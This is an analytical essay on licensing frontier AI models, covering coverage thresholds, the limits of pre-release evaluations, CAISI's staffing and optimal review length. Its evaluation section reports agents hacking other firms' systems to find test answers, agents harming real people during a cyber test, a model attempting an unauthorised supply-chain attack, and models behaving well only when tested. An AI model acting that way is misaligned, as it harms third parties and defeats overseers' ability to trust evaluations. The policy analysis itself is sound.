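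*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) proposes basing regulation on the developer rather than the model. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, wrote it with Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. The figure is only illustrative.

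These rules can give different results for the same model. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical model, has 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and its developer first trained it on 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The standard approximation for training compute is six times the parameters times the tokens, which gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Later training, mostly reinforcement learning, brings the total to 1.06 × 10^26. The developer had $300 million in revenue last year, all of it from AI, and spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research.

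| Rule | Threshold | Is Larch covered? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Yes, with ten times the computation needed |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Yes, but only because later training counts, and without the fuller duties |
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified level of cyber capability | The developer has to ask the government |
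| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Yes, because of the research spending |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | $1 billion in research spending | Yes |

### What to count as training

Larch crosses California's threshold only because SB 53 counts the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Counting these later stages mattered little when legislators first proposed compute thresholds. The standard view then was that about 99 percent of the computation went into the original run. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put later training at 10 to 20 percent of the total and expected the share to rise.

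The two writers list other cases that a compute threshold has to address. A developer may generate artificial training data with another model, restart a failed run, or try a technique that doesn't work. A developer might also use a covered model to find a more efficient design, then train a successor with far less computation.

The European Commission has answered several of these questions. Developers must count the computation used to produce private artificial data, including data they discarded, but not data that anyone can download. They can leave out failed experiments that contributed only to their staff's knowledge. Their estimates must be accurate to within 30 percent. These answers are workable but somewhat arbitrary, and another authority could reasonably choose different ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a model could then be covered in one American state and exempt in the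 next, and that companies would arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

### How a compute threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *k* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C* / *k*^*t* after *t* years. For example, if a model needs 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold a year, a developer could match it two years from now with 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is barely above the EU's threshold and far below California's. After another year, the requirement would be about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both.

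The threefold rate is an assumption. If the computation needed fell twofold a year, the same capability would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, and if it fell fivefold, 4 × 10^24. AI may also be changing the rate. If AI assistance made software progress twice as fast, the low end of Cotra's range for the recent acceleration, a threefold yearly fall would become ninefold, and the capability would need only 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP after two years. In the Foundation for American Innovation's June essay, Ball expected Mythos's capabilities to need much less computation within 6, 12 and 18 months.

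Meanwhile, companies build larger models, so a fixed threshold covers more and more of them, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. Lowering the threshold would catch models that reach today's dangerous capabilities with less computation, but it would also cover more ordinary models. Raising it would have the opposite effect. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to limit the overreach by also requiring that the computation cost at least $100 million, which would have exempted cheaper models, including any dangerous ones.

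Somebody therefore has to keep revising the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission must adjust it when technology requires, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that a review was among the year's priorities. Two months later, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can't make them itself.

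### The defence of compute thresholds

One large advantage of computation over the alternatives is that developers know it early. They have to plan a long training run and reserve chips for it, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start. A developer that foresees passing 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks. Officials can therefore learn of a model months before anyone could test it, which would help them start a licence review early.

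The estimate is also easy to make. A developer multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed in use. For instance, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running for 90 days at 40 percent of that speed, perform about 6.2 × 10^25 operations. A university laboratory or start-up that could never afford such a run can tell without a lawyer or testing programme that the rule does not apply to it.

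California has asked its Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because outsiders often do not know how much computation a company used. For example, Ball and Ramakrishnan could not establish whether several OpenAI models had passed 10^26 operations.

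The case for a compute threshold is strongest if it serves as a coarse filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" but still considers it the most suitable starting point for now. A licensing rule based on the threshold alone would rely on it much more heavily, because exceeding it would be enough to keep a model off the market.

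### The circularity of a capability test

A capability test measures something much closer to the danger, but it is circular as a trigger, because somebody must evaluate a model to find out whether the law requires an evaluation. Executive Order 14409 is circular in this way. Its benchmark is classified, so a developer can't work out whether its model is covered and has to ask the government, which must then assess the model to decide whether it belongs in the government's assessment programme.

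This circularity is mostly a nuisance for a leading laboratory, which tests its models anyway and can guess that its next one will need a licence. It matters more for everyone else. Either every small developer has to submit its models to prove them exempt, or the government examines only the models that someone chooses to submit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the incentives a worse problem. If discovering a dangerous capability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. They think this would be particularly harmful while the public depends on the companies for most of what it knows about frontier models. Dangerous properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and experts still disagree about which properties should cause alarm. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a good regulatory system should help settle these questions,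 so its coverage should not depend on the answers.

A simple first filter can avoid this circularity. The EU roughly follows this approach, presuming that a model is covered if its training used enough computation and settling disputes by looking at capability. Developers can support their case with benchmark scores extrapolated from smaller models before the larger one exists. A legislator could also presume that the successor to any covered model is covered. But the filter can miss a model that is unexpectedly capable for its size, and that model may then never get the test that would have shown the danger.

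### Covering the company instead

The entity-based approach starts from the idea that frontier AI resembles banking more than drugs, as Ball and Ramakrishnan think it does. Regulators can examine a drug once because it changes little after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because its products can become dangerous overnight if its processes fail. Some of the AI risks Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, such as a stolen algorithm or an employee who sabotages safety systems, have little to do with any particular model. Others arise when models are combined. For example, a company might have one model that acts very capably on its own but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker one that has that knowledge. Testing each model separately could miss what they can do together.

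Their trigger also avoids the question of when a changed model counts as a new one. A covered developer might report at fixed intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or offering to customers. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious new risk, whether or not it called the result a new model.

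A company could try to evade the rule by splitting its research spending among subsidiaries. The writers answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected firms as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. SB 53's revenue test also counts affiliates. The writers admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models from companies well behind the frontier. The California legislature acknowledged the same gap and suggested that further laws might be needed.

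A company's spending can determine whether the law covers it, but an authority that approves releases also has to know which releases need approval. Regular reports can cover everything a company does, whereas an approval applies to a particular release. Governments could instead license the company itself, somewhat as they license the operators of nuclear plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention such supervision as the strict end of a range, without endorsing it. It would be closer to Anderljung and colleagues' development licence than to a rule about release. By June 2026 Ball was about to join OpenAI and, in the Foundation for American Innovation's essay, was proposing private auditors for the large laboratories.

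### Hard cases

The table applies the three kinds of threshold to models that fit none of them neatly.

| Case | Training compute | Measured capability | Size of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model distilled from a large one | Usually misses it | Catches it if somebody tests it | Catches a large company's model, misses a small rival's |
| Modest model given much more computation when it answers | Misses it | Catches it only if testers allow as much computation | Catches it if the developer is large |
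| Licensed model fine-tuned every week | Catches it, but may not require a new review | Catches the versions that somebody retests | Catches the developer throughout |
| Model that keeps learning or differs by user | Depends on whether later learning counts | Catches only the versions tested | Catches a large developer |
| Model never released | Catches it if the duty begins with training | Catches it if the developer must submit it | Catches a large developer |
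| Open weights that others modify | Usually misses the modified version | Catches it if somebody finds and tests it | Misses most of the people who modify it |

A small model can be very capable, so a threshold based on training computation can miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months later and probably took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Distillation, or training on a larger model's answers, makes this problem worse. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer does not have to count the computation that trained the larger model, and SB 53 does not mention distillation. If a large company distilled Larch, the Commission might still treat both versions as one model. A start-up that distilled Larch through Larch's public service would probably escape every threshold except a capability test,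 unless the Commission designated its model.

Computation spent when a model is used creates a similar gap. Suppose a modest model has a 2 percent chance of finding a working attack on each attempt, and it can check whether an attempt worked. With 100 independent attempts, it has a 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent, chance of succeeding at least once. Its training total is the same whether it gets one attempt or 100. An official who gave the model one attempt would find it nearly harmless, but a customer with the budget for 100 would probably find a working attack. Ball and Ramakrishnan extend the point to hundreds of small models working in parallel, none of which would cross a training threshold alone.

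Weekly fine-tuning also raises the question of how long an approval lasts. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the original developer's later changes never create a new model under the guidelines, so its duties continue. That rule suits continuous duties but would work badly for a licence, because the version on sale in December might behave quite differently from the one officials approved in March. If every update needed a 30-day review, a developer that updated weekly would have about four versions waiting at any time. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version, but leaves each large developer to decide what is substantial and explain how it decides. A licensing authority is unlikely to want applicants to make that choice.

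Such rules would be even harder to apply to models that learn while people use them. Ball expects that the weights could eventually change hourly and differ for every customer. Counting all of that learning as training could push a widely used but unremarkable model over a compute threshold, while excluding it would let a model grow more capable without changing its official total. An evaluation covers only the version tested, and there is no obvious moment to require a release licence. Supervising the developer works best for these models because it does not depend on a fixed product.

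A licence for release would not apply to a model that a company only uses internally, but any of three thresholds could bring that model under reporting duties. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a large enough model. The EU's definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before they reach the market, but the Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. Anthropic wants risk reports to include internal models that are substantially riskier than those it sells.

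Open weights are the hardest case for all of them, because the authorities may not know who made the dangerous version. The EU's guidelines suggest treating someone who modifies a model as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission admits that few modifications may reach this level today. Someone who trained away the safeguards with a thousandth of the original compute would fall far short of it, and seems to escape SB 53 as well, since they would not have supplied the 10^26 operations themselves. An authority could instead judge the original release on the assumption that people would modify the model, but it would then have to predict what strangers might do with the weights.

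### What a mistake costs

Every threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. How much these errors matter depends on what the rule requires for covered models. Suppose that 40 models pass a compute threshold in a year and two of them are dangerous. Under a reporting duty, the developers of the other 38 lose some staff time. A licence that holds each model for 30 days after it is otherwise ready would delay those 38 models by a total of 1,140 days. Ball writes in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation that a developer earns back a significant part of the training cost in the few months before rivals catch up. If that period lasts four months, a 30-day wait uses up a quarter of it.

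Under both systems, a dangerous model that the rules miss goes on sale without government review. When the rules do catch one, a licence does more good than a report, because officials can refuse the licence but may only learn of the danger from a report. The threshold has to weigh the benefit of covering dangerous models against the burden of covering safe ones. Let *p* be the chance that a borderline model is dangerous, *B* the harm that coverage would prevent if it is, and *F* the burden of covering it if it is not. Coverage is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*.

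With made-up values of 100 for *B* and 10 for *F*, a licence is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above about 9 percent. A report might prevent much less harm, with *B* at 20, but *F* might be only 0.2, so a report would be worthwhile above about 1 percent. If the real values are similar, legislators should set a low threshold for reports and a much higher one for licences. Copying a compute threshold from a reporting law into a licensing law would stop many releases for little benefit.

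The procedure for correcting misclassified models would also need to change. A developer that contests its classification under the EU's AI Act must keep meeting the duties until the Commission accepts its argument. That is tolerable when the duties are tests and paperwork, but under a licensing rule the same procedure would keep a harmless model off the market until officials agreed that it didn't need a licence.

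## Whether a review could tell a safe model from a dangerous one

Even if a law defines exactly which models need a licence, officials may be unable to decide whether to grant one. They need a standard for how safe a model must be, a test that shows whether a model meets it, and staff who can run the test or check the developer's results. Some critics of licensing argue that governments have none of these for frontier models.

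### What makes drug approval work

In *An FDA for AI?*, the most careful study of the problem, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked what allows the FDA to do its job and whether frontier AI offers the same conditions. Neither is an opponent of licensing. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA.

Under approval regulation, a regulator makes a firm test its product before going further, then uses the results to decide whether it may. Regulators can dictate how firms test because they need particular results for their decision, and firms comply because they want approval. Drug companies also make more money from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company has to stay on good terms with the agency. Most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision.

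| What approval needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | The law defines when a molecule counts as new | Developers and users can change a model by fine-tuning it or adding software around it |
| Firms that officials can identify | Patents and costly trials make the firms well known | The leading developers are well known, but cheaper training could add many more, and other companies often run the models |
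| Risks that tests can measure | Researchers know the usual harms, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur | Nobody has a complete list of the harms or established indicators of the catastrophic ones |
| Testing that officials can observe | Firms register drugs before human trials, and outside clinics and statisticians take part | Developers do much of their testing in private and document it inconsistently |
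| Development that is hard to hide | Insurers and drug-enforcement agencies make it hard to sell unapproved products | Data centres can detect large training runs, but stolen or foreign models may escape notice |

Carpenter and Ezell see two main obstacles. The first is enforcing rigorous tests and restrictions on developers. The second, perhaps more important, is that AI evaluators mostly lack the large samples and well-defined risks that drug regulators work with. Researchers in a drug trial can count cases of liver damage among thousands of patients, but a frontier model could cause harms that nobody has imagined. Testers often red-team a model, attacking it to find its flaws, but they tend to try attacks they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, whose stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

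Neither author thinks these obstacles make approval impossible. The first federal drug law, in 1906, let officials act against most medicines only after they were on sale. Congress required review before sale in the 1930s, after advances in pharmacology and several crises, and proof of effectiveness in 1962. AI regulation could develop similarly. Officials would learn from required reports which harms to look for, researchers would standardise their tests, and officials might then gain a veto over releases.

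The weakness of this gradual approach, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that society might not recover from the worst harms. The drug laws improved after disasters that killed limited numbers of people. If the first AI catastrophe were much larger, there might be no chance to write a better law. That possibility is a reason to consider strict rules before the tests are good.

### Abilities that testers miss

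An evaluation shows what a model did in a particular test, while a licensing authority needs to know the most it could do. Performance increasingly depends on scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. IFP, a think tank that estimated the cost of CAISI's work in May 2026, points out that evaluators have to experiment to find the set-up that brings out a model's full ability. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. A criminal who finds a better set-up could get results that the testers never saw.

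Even with a good set-up, testers need many attempts to rule out a rare success. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical model, fails in all 30 of its attempts to break into a test network. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 9.5 percent chance of success on each would still fail all 30 about one time in 20, since 0.905^30 is about 0.05. At that success rate, an attacker who tried 50 times would have a 99 percent chance of getting in at least once. Ruling out a success rate above one in a thousand with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 straight failures. Testers can repeat a computer task that often, but that helps only if their attempts are as good as the attacker's.

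Scores can also be too high because agents sometimes cheat. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, lists a research post on the problem. In OpenAI's July tests, agents got into other companies' systems to look for the answers. This showed real hacking ability, but a score for the assigned tasks would not have measured it properly.

More realistic tests are also more dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used that access to act against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October 1 it could resume most of its work. If a licence had depended on those tests,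 officials would have had to approve models without them during the pause or keep every applicant waiting.

### Cyber ability and misalignment

Despite these difficulties, hacking is one of the easier dangerous abilities to measure. An attack on a test system either works or it doesn't, and evaluators can give many models the same tasks. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Measurements this precise could support a rule requiring stronger safeguards for models above a certain level of cyber ability. The US government has started with the same ability, and the framework it completed in August tests models for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

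Misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, is much harder to test for. Evaluators need to know how the model would behave if it had a real opportunity to do harm, but they see only how it behaves in a test. Carpenter and Ezell cited research suggesting that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. If Larch can recognise an evaluation and always behaves well in one, testers learn little more from a thousand good results than from the first, so repeating the test does not help as it did with hacking.

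Regulators can learn more from bad test results than from good ones. On October 23, the AI Security Institute published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain during one of the institute's tests. A regulator could reasonably refuse a licence because of that attempt. But if the model had behaved well throughout, the regulator still would not have known whether it was aligned.

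Researchers can also look for misalignment by studying the computations inside a model, testing it in more realistic settings, or monitoring it during use. None of these methods yet gives a regulator a reliable way to pass or fail a model. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops.

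The safety researchers who oppose licensing worry most about misaligned models, which are the hardest to identify. A release review is better at finding models that would help people commit cyberattacks. A licence limited to that danger would therefore have a much stronger scientific basis than one meant to certify a model as safe in general.

### Safeguards that fail after approval

When a developer wants to sell a model that testers know is dangerous without its safeguards, the authority has to judge whether the safeguards will hold. Fable 5 is the main recent example. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Within three days of the public release, Amazon's researchers had found a way past the safeguards. The episode shows that testing before a launch can miss a weakness that outsiders soon find, though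 it shows little about the danger of Fable 5 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things.

Anthropic could add a new filter because it runs the model on its own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot fix the copies that other people have downloaded. In October the AI Security Institute reported on a safeguard that removes dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models. The safeguard was effective but might not survive fine-tuning. An authority could find it satisfactory and approve a model that users later made dangerous.

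Dean Ball argues in his June essay *What Should Be Done* that developers can improve safeguards only through large-scale real use. Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5 were very tight, and he thinks experience with customers would have let the company make them less intrusive without making the model less safe. This is a good reason to expect every safeguard to need repair, though a limited release could provide some of that experience at less risk.

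Supporters of licensing can accept much of this. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, calls for mandatory vetting and a ban on releasing models that fail. But it also describes a finding of safety as "an assessment, not a scientific fact", and proposes decisions that expire and that officials can reverse.

### The missing standard

Even with good measurements, officials would still have to decide what result is acceptable. Ball claimed in June that the administration did not know what a developer would have to show before broadly releasing a model as capable as Mythos. A standard was reportedly in preparation, but he doubted its quality and thought one issued immediately might be out of date by September. He expected officials to refuse every request for public release until they had a standard they trusted.

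That prediction soon proved wrong. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 on June 30 and cleared GPT-5.6 a week later. No published standard explained either decision, so Ball's complaint about missing criteria still applied.

The unpublished August framework may contain a standard, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the testing metrics or when companies would start using them. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share assessments under the classified cyber benchmark with developers and researchers. Secrecy might stop developers from training models to pass the test, but a developer whose model failed might not know what to fix.

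A regulator writing a public standard could draw on the safety policies that AI companies have already published. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such policies. The policies METR studied set capability thresholds, such as being able to help someone develop biological weapons or to automate AI research. Ball considers the leading laboratories' policies the best starting point. But a company writes its policy to govern its own decisions. A regulator would have to decide how strong the safeguards must be above each threshold, how much evidence to demand, and whether to hold every company to the same terms.

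Government evaluators are at an earlier stage. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced in July that a network of ten institutes, including the American and British ones, had completed its first guidance on good practice. In October, the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. The institute hoped to help develop better practices, which "could later inform formal technical standards".

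In a June 2026 exchange with the AI researcher Adrien Ecoffet, Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, complained that the safety field had not written usable standards for releasing models. The criticism is partly fair, because researchers have produced many evaluations and safety policies but no agreed pass mark. However, developers hold much of the evidence that outsiders would need to set one. How much risk to accept is also a political choice that researchers have no authority to make for everyone else.

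### CAISI's money and staff

CAISI would be an obvious choice to run a licensing system, but it is small. IFP puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and standards, and up to $84 million to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan. The president requested $27 million for 2027. Even the $84 million estimate covers evaluation and advice, but not deciding licence applications or defending refusals in court.

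The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the funding ratio at about eight to one, apparently because it leaves out the loan. For comparison, US government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, according to Carpenter and Ezell.

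In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. In November the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent head. Ball cites reports that most of its staff were under a stop-work order for much of the Mythos crisis, but Transformer's sources say that testing continued.

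Outsiders also have less chance to check CAISI's methods. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and the Associated Press found in November that it was no longer publishing its research. NIST's site lists at least one exception, an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16.

Money and political support could solve many of these problems. Ball doubts that a government agency can offer the pay, computing power and flexibility that top experts expect. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that the British institute has attracted leading technical people though it pays less than companies do. CAISI also has leading technical people, including Paul Christiano, who used to head alignment research at OpenAI.

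People on both sides of the licensing debate also support more funding. Sexton asks for at least $100 million a year. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro opposes licensing on free-market grounds and rejects the comparison with drugs because he considers AI models closer to software or publishing. But he still wants Congress to give CAISI more money to evaluate frontier models.

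### What an imperfect test is worth

The British institute's record is good evidence that imperfect tests are useful. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by evaluating frontier models before release. Developers can fix flaws they learn about before a launch. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found, but none that CAISI found.

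A rough calculation shows how much an imperfect test could help a licensing authority. Suppose again that two of the 40 covered models in a year are dangerous. A test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models and fails 10 percent of safe ones would stop, on average, 1.6 dangerous models and 3.8 safe ones. Of the 34.6 models that passed, 0.4 would be dangerous, so the chance that a model on the market was dangerous would fall from 5 percent to about 1.2 percent. However, the authority would stop more than two safe models for each dangerous one.

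This calculation assumes that people are as careful with an approved model as they would have been without a licence. Neil Chilson, one of the free-market critics, told Politico that approval would "create a false sense of security", because a laboratory can study only so much about a technology with so many uses. If the test catches a share *s* of dangerous models, misplaced trust makes each one that gets through *k* times as harmful, and refused models do no harm, then licensing still reduces total harm as long as (1 − *s*) × *k* is less than 1.

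If a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models, misplaced trust would outweigh the benefit only if it made the remaining ones more than five times as harmful. If the test catches only 10 percent, an increase in harm of just over 11 percent would be enough. A catch rate of 10 percent may be closer to the truth for misaligned models that can recognise a test. False confidence is therefore a serious objection to certifying a model as aligned, but a modest one to a good cyber review. Officials could reduce the problem by stating exactly what they tested and never simply calling a model safe.

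Supporters can also argue that a licence would lead to better tests. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a regulator usually makes firms collect more evidence than they would on their own. The FDA's standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and experimental methods. Once firms have approval, they have much less reason to keep testing. The paper cites a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. AI developers may be just as unlikely to keep a promise to test after release.

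A legal duty to submit models for testing might create much of the same demand for tests without a veto. The British institute developed its evaluations without a licensing law, but it depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models. The power to refuse a licence would put more pressure on a developer that supplied poor evidence. It would work best where researchers already know what a good test looks like, as they largely do for hacking. For misalignment, a licensing law could increase funding and effort, but researchers would still have to invent a test that a deceptive model could not pass.

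## How long a review should last: what delay buys and what it costs

Even a test that catches most dangerous models has to end. Reviewers tend to find the easy problems first, so they find less with each further day. Meanwhile, the people waiting for the model may lose as much on the thirtieth day as on the first. A simple formula, with made-up numbers for illustration, shows how these two facts determine the best length for a review.

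### A formula for the best length

The value of a review of *t* days is the harm it can be expected to prevent minus the cost of waiting:

V(*t*) = *q* × *H* × D(*t*) − *c* × *t*

Here *q* is the chance that the AI model has a serious danger that its developer could fix, and *H* is the harm if nobody finds it before release. D(*t*) is the chance that a review of *t* days finds such a danger if it exists, and *c* is the cost of one day's delay. To reflect the slowing pace of discovery, let

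D(*t*) = *m* × (1 − e^(−*t*/τ))

where *m* is the largest share of dangers that reviewers could find if they had unlimited time. The Greek letter τ (tau) measures their speed. After τ days they have found about 63 percent of what they will ever find.

A review should continue as long as one more day prevents more harm than it costs. The two amounts are equal at

*t** = τ × ln(*q* × *H* × *m* / (*c* × τ))

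where ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is negative, the best length is zero.

Suppose each day of delay does 1 unit of harm, one model in 20 is dangerous, and an undetected danger does 2,000 units of harm, so *q* × *H* is 100. Let τ be 10 days. If a good cyber test could find 80 percent of dangers (*m* = 0.8), the best review length is 10 × ln 8, or about 21 days. The 21st day prevents 1.03 units of harm, and the 22nd prevents only 0.93. If *m* is 0.2, the best length falls to 7 days. If *m* is 0.1, which may be closer to the truth for misaligned models that can recognise a test, even the first day does slightly more harm than it prevents, so the best length is zero.

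| Length of review | Value if *m* = 0.8 | Value if *m* = 0.2 | Value if *m* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 33 | 3 | −2 |
| 13 days | 45 | 2 | −6 |
| 21 days | 49 | −3 | −12 |
| 30 days | 46 | −11 | −20 |
| 90 days | −10 | −70 | −80 |

The best length also rises with the stakes, but slowly. Each doubling of *H* adds about 7 days, and a tenfold increase adds 23. Somebody who thinks an undetected danger would do 20,000 units of harm should want a review of 44 days with the good test, and 23 days even with the worst one. People who fear a catastrophe can therefore reasonably support a long review even if they have little faith in the tests.

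The formula assumes that the developer can fix any danger immediately and at no cost, and that reviewers never raise a false alarm. It also assumes that the review does not change the developer's behaviour, and that nobody can withdraw a released model that turns out to be dangerous. It leaves out what the company does with the model during the review, including any growth in the internal-public gap.

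It also counts every day of review as a day of delay, although a review can overlap with the developer's other work. Suppose officials receive Larch, the hypothetical model, on April 20, 11 days before its planned May 1 launch. With the good test, they should still take 21 days, so Larch would launch on May 11, ten days late.

### Project Glasswing and the defenders' head start

A delay can do good even if officials find nothing, because people who defend computer systems can use the time. Project Glasswing is the largest attempt at this so far. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on May 22 that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla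 fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Patching flaws soon became harder than finding them. Anthropic was also scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By late May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

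Later figures vary widely by source. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic said its count of more than 33,000 serious flaws was probably too low because it relied on a survey of only some partners. Outsiders cannot check most of these claims.

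The evidence they can check is less impressive. VulnCheck, a security company that has followed the project sceptically, examined Anthropic's public list of open-source findings in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). On November 2 the list had 37,966 entries. Anthropic had marked 217 of them as fixed, only 15 more than in early September. VulnCheck had also catalogued 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. Attackers may have exploited so few because most of the flaws were of little use to them, or because defenders fixed them in time.

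*Glasswing* (2026), from the German AI site KIberblick, argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures. It also notes that the public list omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own software. The total is a poor measure of how much work maintainers have left undone, because it includes unchecked findings. By May, Anthropic and the security firms working with it had assessed fewer than a third of the open-source flaws that Mythos rated as serious.

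The evidence suggests that a head start helps companies that can repair and update their own products. It helps much less for volunteer projects that already have more reports than they can handle. A longer delay would help those projects only if somebody also gave them people or money to write the patches.

### How long a head start lasts

The advantage ends when attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have such models within 6 to 12 months and warned that these developers could release them without safeguards against misuse. The AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail leading closed ones by four to seven months in cyber tasks, which implies a similar or slightly shorter period.

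Others think there was little advantage to begin with. During the shutdown of Fable 5, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, argued in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that Mythos's capabilities were spreading. He pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a British test of multi-step hacking in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. Chinese companies released two capable open models around the same time. Krikorian concedes that none of this proves these models were Mythos's equal, and that a restriction can provide "friction and time". The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denying that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla's results are some evidence against Schneier, although the company may also have searched harder the second time.

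Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how long defenders need. A patch takes two weeks to write on average, and the software industry usually then waits about 45 days before publishing details of the flaw, so that users can install the update. That makes about 59 days from report to publication, not counting the time to find and verify the flaw. A 30-day head start would end while many users were still unprotected. Ninety days would leave about a month for finding and verifying flaws. Glasswing's first partners had 63 days before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards.

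### When waiting itself helps

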